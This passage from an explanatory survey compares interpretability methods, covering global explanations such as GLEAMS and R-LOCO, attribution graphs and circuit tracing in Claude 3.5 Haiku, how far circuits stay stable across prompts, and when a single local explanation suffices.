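GLEAMS works less well with many features. Visani and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with the features' effects on a neural network's errors within a box-shaped region of the inputs. On wine data, the correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS and 0.53 for SHAP, but on house sales data, which has more features, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.82 for SHAP. GLEAMS also assumes continuous features, so it doesn't suit words.

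Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, trains one predictor with all the features and others that each leave out one feature. For each input, a feature's importance is how much worse the prediction is without it. R-LOCO then groups inputs with similar feature importances and explains each input with its group's average importances.

For the model with two formulas, 97% of R-LOCO's top-ranked features were ones the model had used for that input, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. On a more complex model, the figures were 67%, 44% and 44%. These tests suit R-LOCO, since the models switch between regions. R-LOCO retrains without a feature, so it probably shares the weakness of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, when two features carry the same information.

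Only submodular pick has been through a test on text here, since the other three studies used simulated data and tables:

| Method | What the user receives | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | A varied set of single explanations | Film reviews |
| GAM | One typical explanation per group, with the group's size | Simulated data, mushroom records |
| GLEAMS | A linear model for each region of inputs | Data on wine, house sales and Parkinson's disease |
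| R-LOCO | The average importance of features in each group | Simulated data, data on diabetes and California |

### Attribution graphs

Word scores link the input directly to the output. An attribution graph also shows steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one for a single prompt as follows:

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. It does this with millions of internal features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.
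2. They add whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt as separate "error nodes" and hold the attention weights fixed. The combined network then gives exactly the model's output for the prompt.
3. They calculate the strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and lowers the share of the behavior explained by 20%.

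*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step for this prompt, although the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

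But the attention weights and error nodes come from one prompt, so the graph is a local explanation too. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a function around one point, which can become inaccurate further away. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The researchers found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they studied.

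Readers can generalize too hastily from the labels on internal features, just as they can from "memorable". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. So a feature labeled "say 'during'" from one prompt would be inactive on some other prompts that lead to the same word.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to study connections that are the same for every prompt. This worked well for small sums, where a feature for answers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Elsewhere, most connections were hard to understand, partly because many link features that are never active together. The graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that the model copied information from a word but not why it attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature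 Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

### Which parts of a graph survive a new prompt

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal et al., 2026) added a single word to the end of exam questions, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, and compared the attribution graphs of three small open models. It labelled the quarter of nodes whose activity varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On science questions, the average activity of variant nodes rose by 108% to 163%, depending on the type of word, while that of core nodes fell by 32% to 42%. The fall in core nodes was statistically significant only for the stronger insults.

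Core nodes are stable partly because the researchers selected them for stability. Influence on the output is a fairer test because the researchers did not use it to select the nodes. It changed by an average of 40% for core nodes, 45% for random nodes and 49% for variant nodes, a small difference. Some of the rise in variant nodes is also unsurprising, because a prompt containing "banana" will activate features for bananas. The study therefore shows that one irrelevant word can change a graph considerably, but it is weaker evidence for a separate core of stable reasoning.

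Larger changes to a prompt have also left some of the graph's features in place. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared graphs for prompts about US places, books, products and paintings. On average, two graphs from the same area shared 29% to 47% of all the features found in either. The paper presents this as stability across phrasings. The figures evidently reflect changes of subject too, because the number of comparisons matches the number of pairs of different subjects. The work started from a comparison of Dallas with Oakland, whose graphs were more alike than about 93% of the US pairs, so generalizing from that example would have overestimated the overlap.

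Other studies disagree about how much carries over from one input to another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a stable core of features across prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) looked for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that are enough to produce its behavior. With 500 connections allowed per circuit, 66 appeared in every circuit for one randomly selected question. In GPT-2, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found different circuits for different sentence templates of the same task. However, a different circuit does not always mean a different method of reaching the answer, since the circuits researchers recover may not uniquely identify the mechanism (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

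Averaging over many prompts can hide such differences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on sums | Score on boxes |
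|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it mostly combined connections from the two separate circuits. A researcher who looked only at its scores could wrongly conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first object in a list and questions about the eighth. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked for the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. They therefore group prompts with similar attributions before looking for a circuit, much as GAM groups explanations, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead varies the phrasing of a single fact and discards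 features whose activity rises for some phrasings and falls for others.

### When one explanation is enough

Some uses of local explanations don't require general knowledge of the model, although Zhou and colleagues argue that people always seek it. Suppose an automatic filter removes someone's comment from a website and the writer wants to contest the decision. The explanation has to be right only about this comment, not about how the filter treats the same words elsewhere. If it names one word, a reviewer can delete the word, rerun the filter and judge whether that word was a good reason for removal.

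A single case can also refute a general claim. If a bank says its loan model never relies on an applicant's gender, one faithful explanation that shows the opposite is enough to prove the bank wrong, though it would not show how often the model relies on gender. As Zhou and colleagues point out, calling a model fair or discriminatory requires evidence from many applicants. The writer of the deleted comment would also need more evidence to argue that the filter is biased against a dialect, or to work out how to phrase the next comment.
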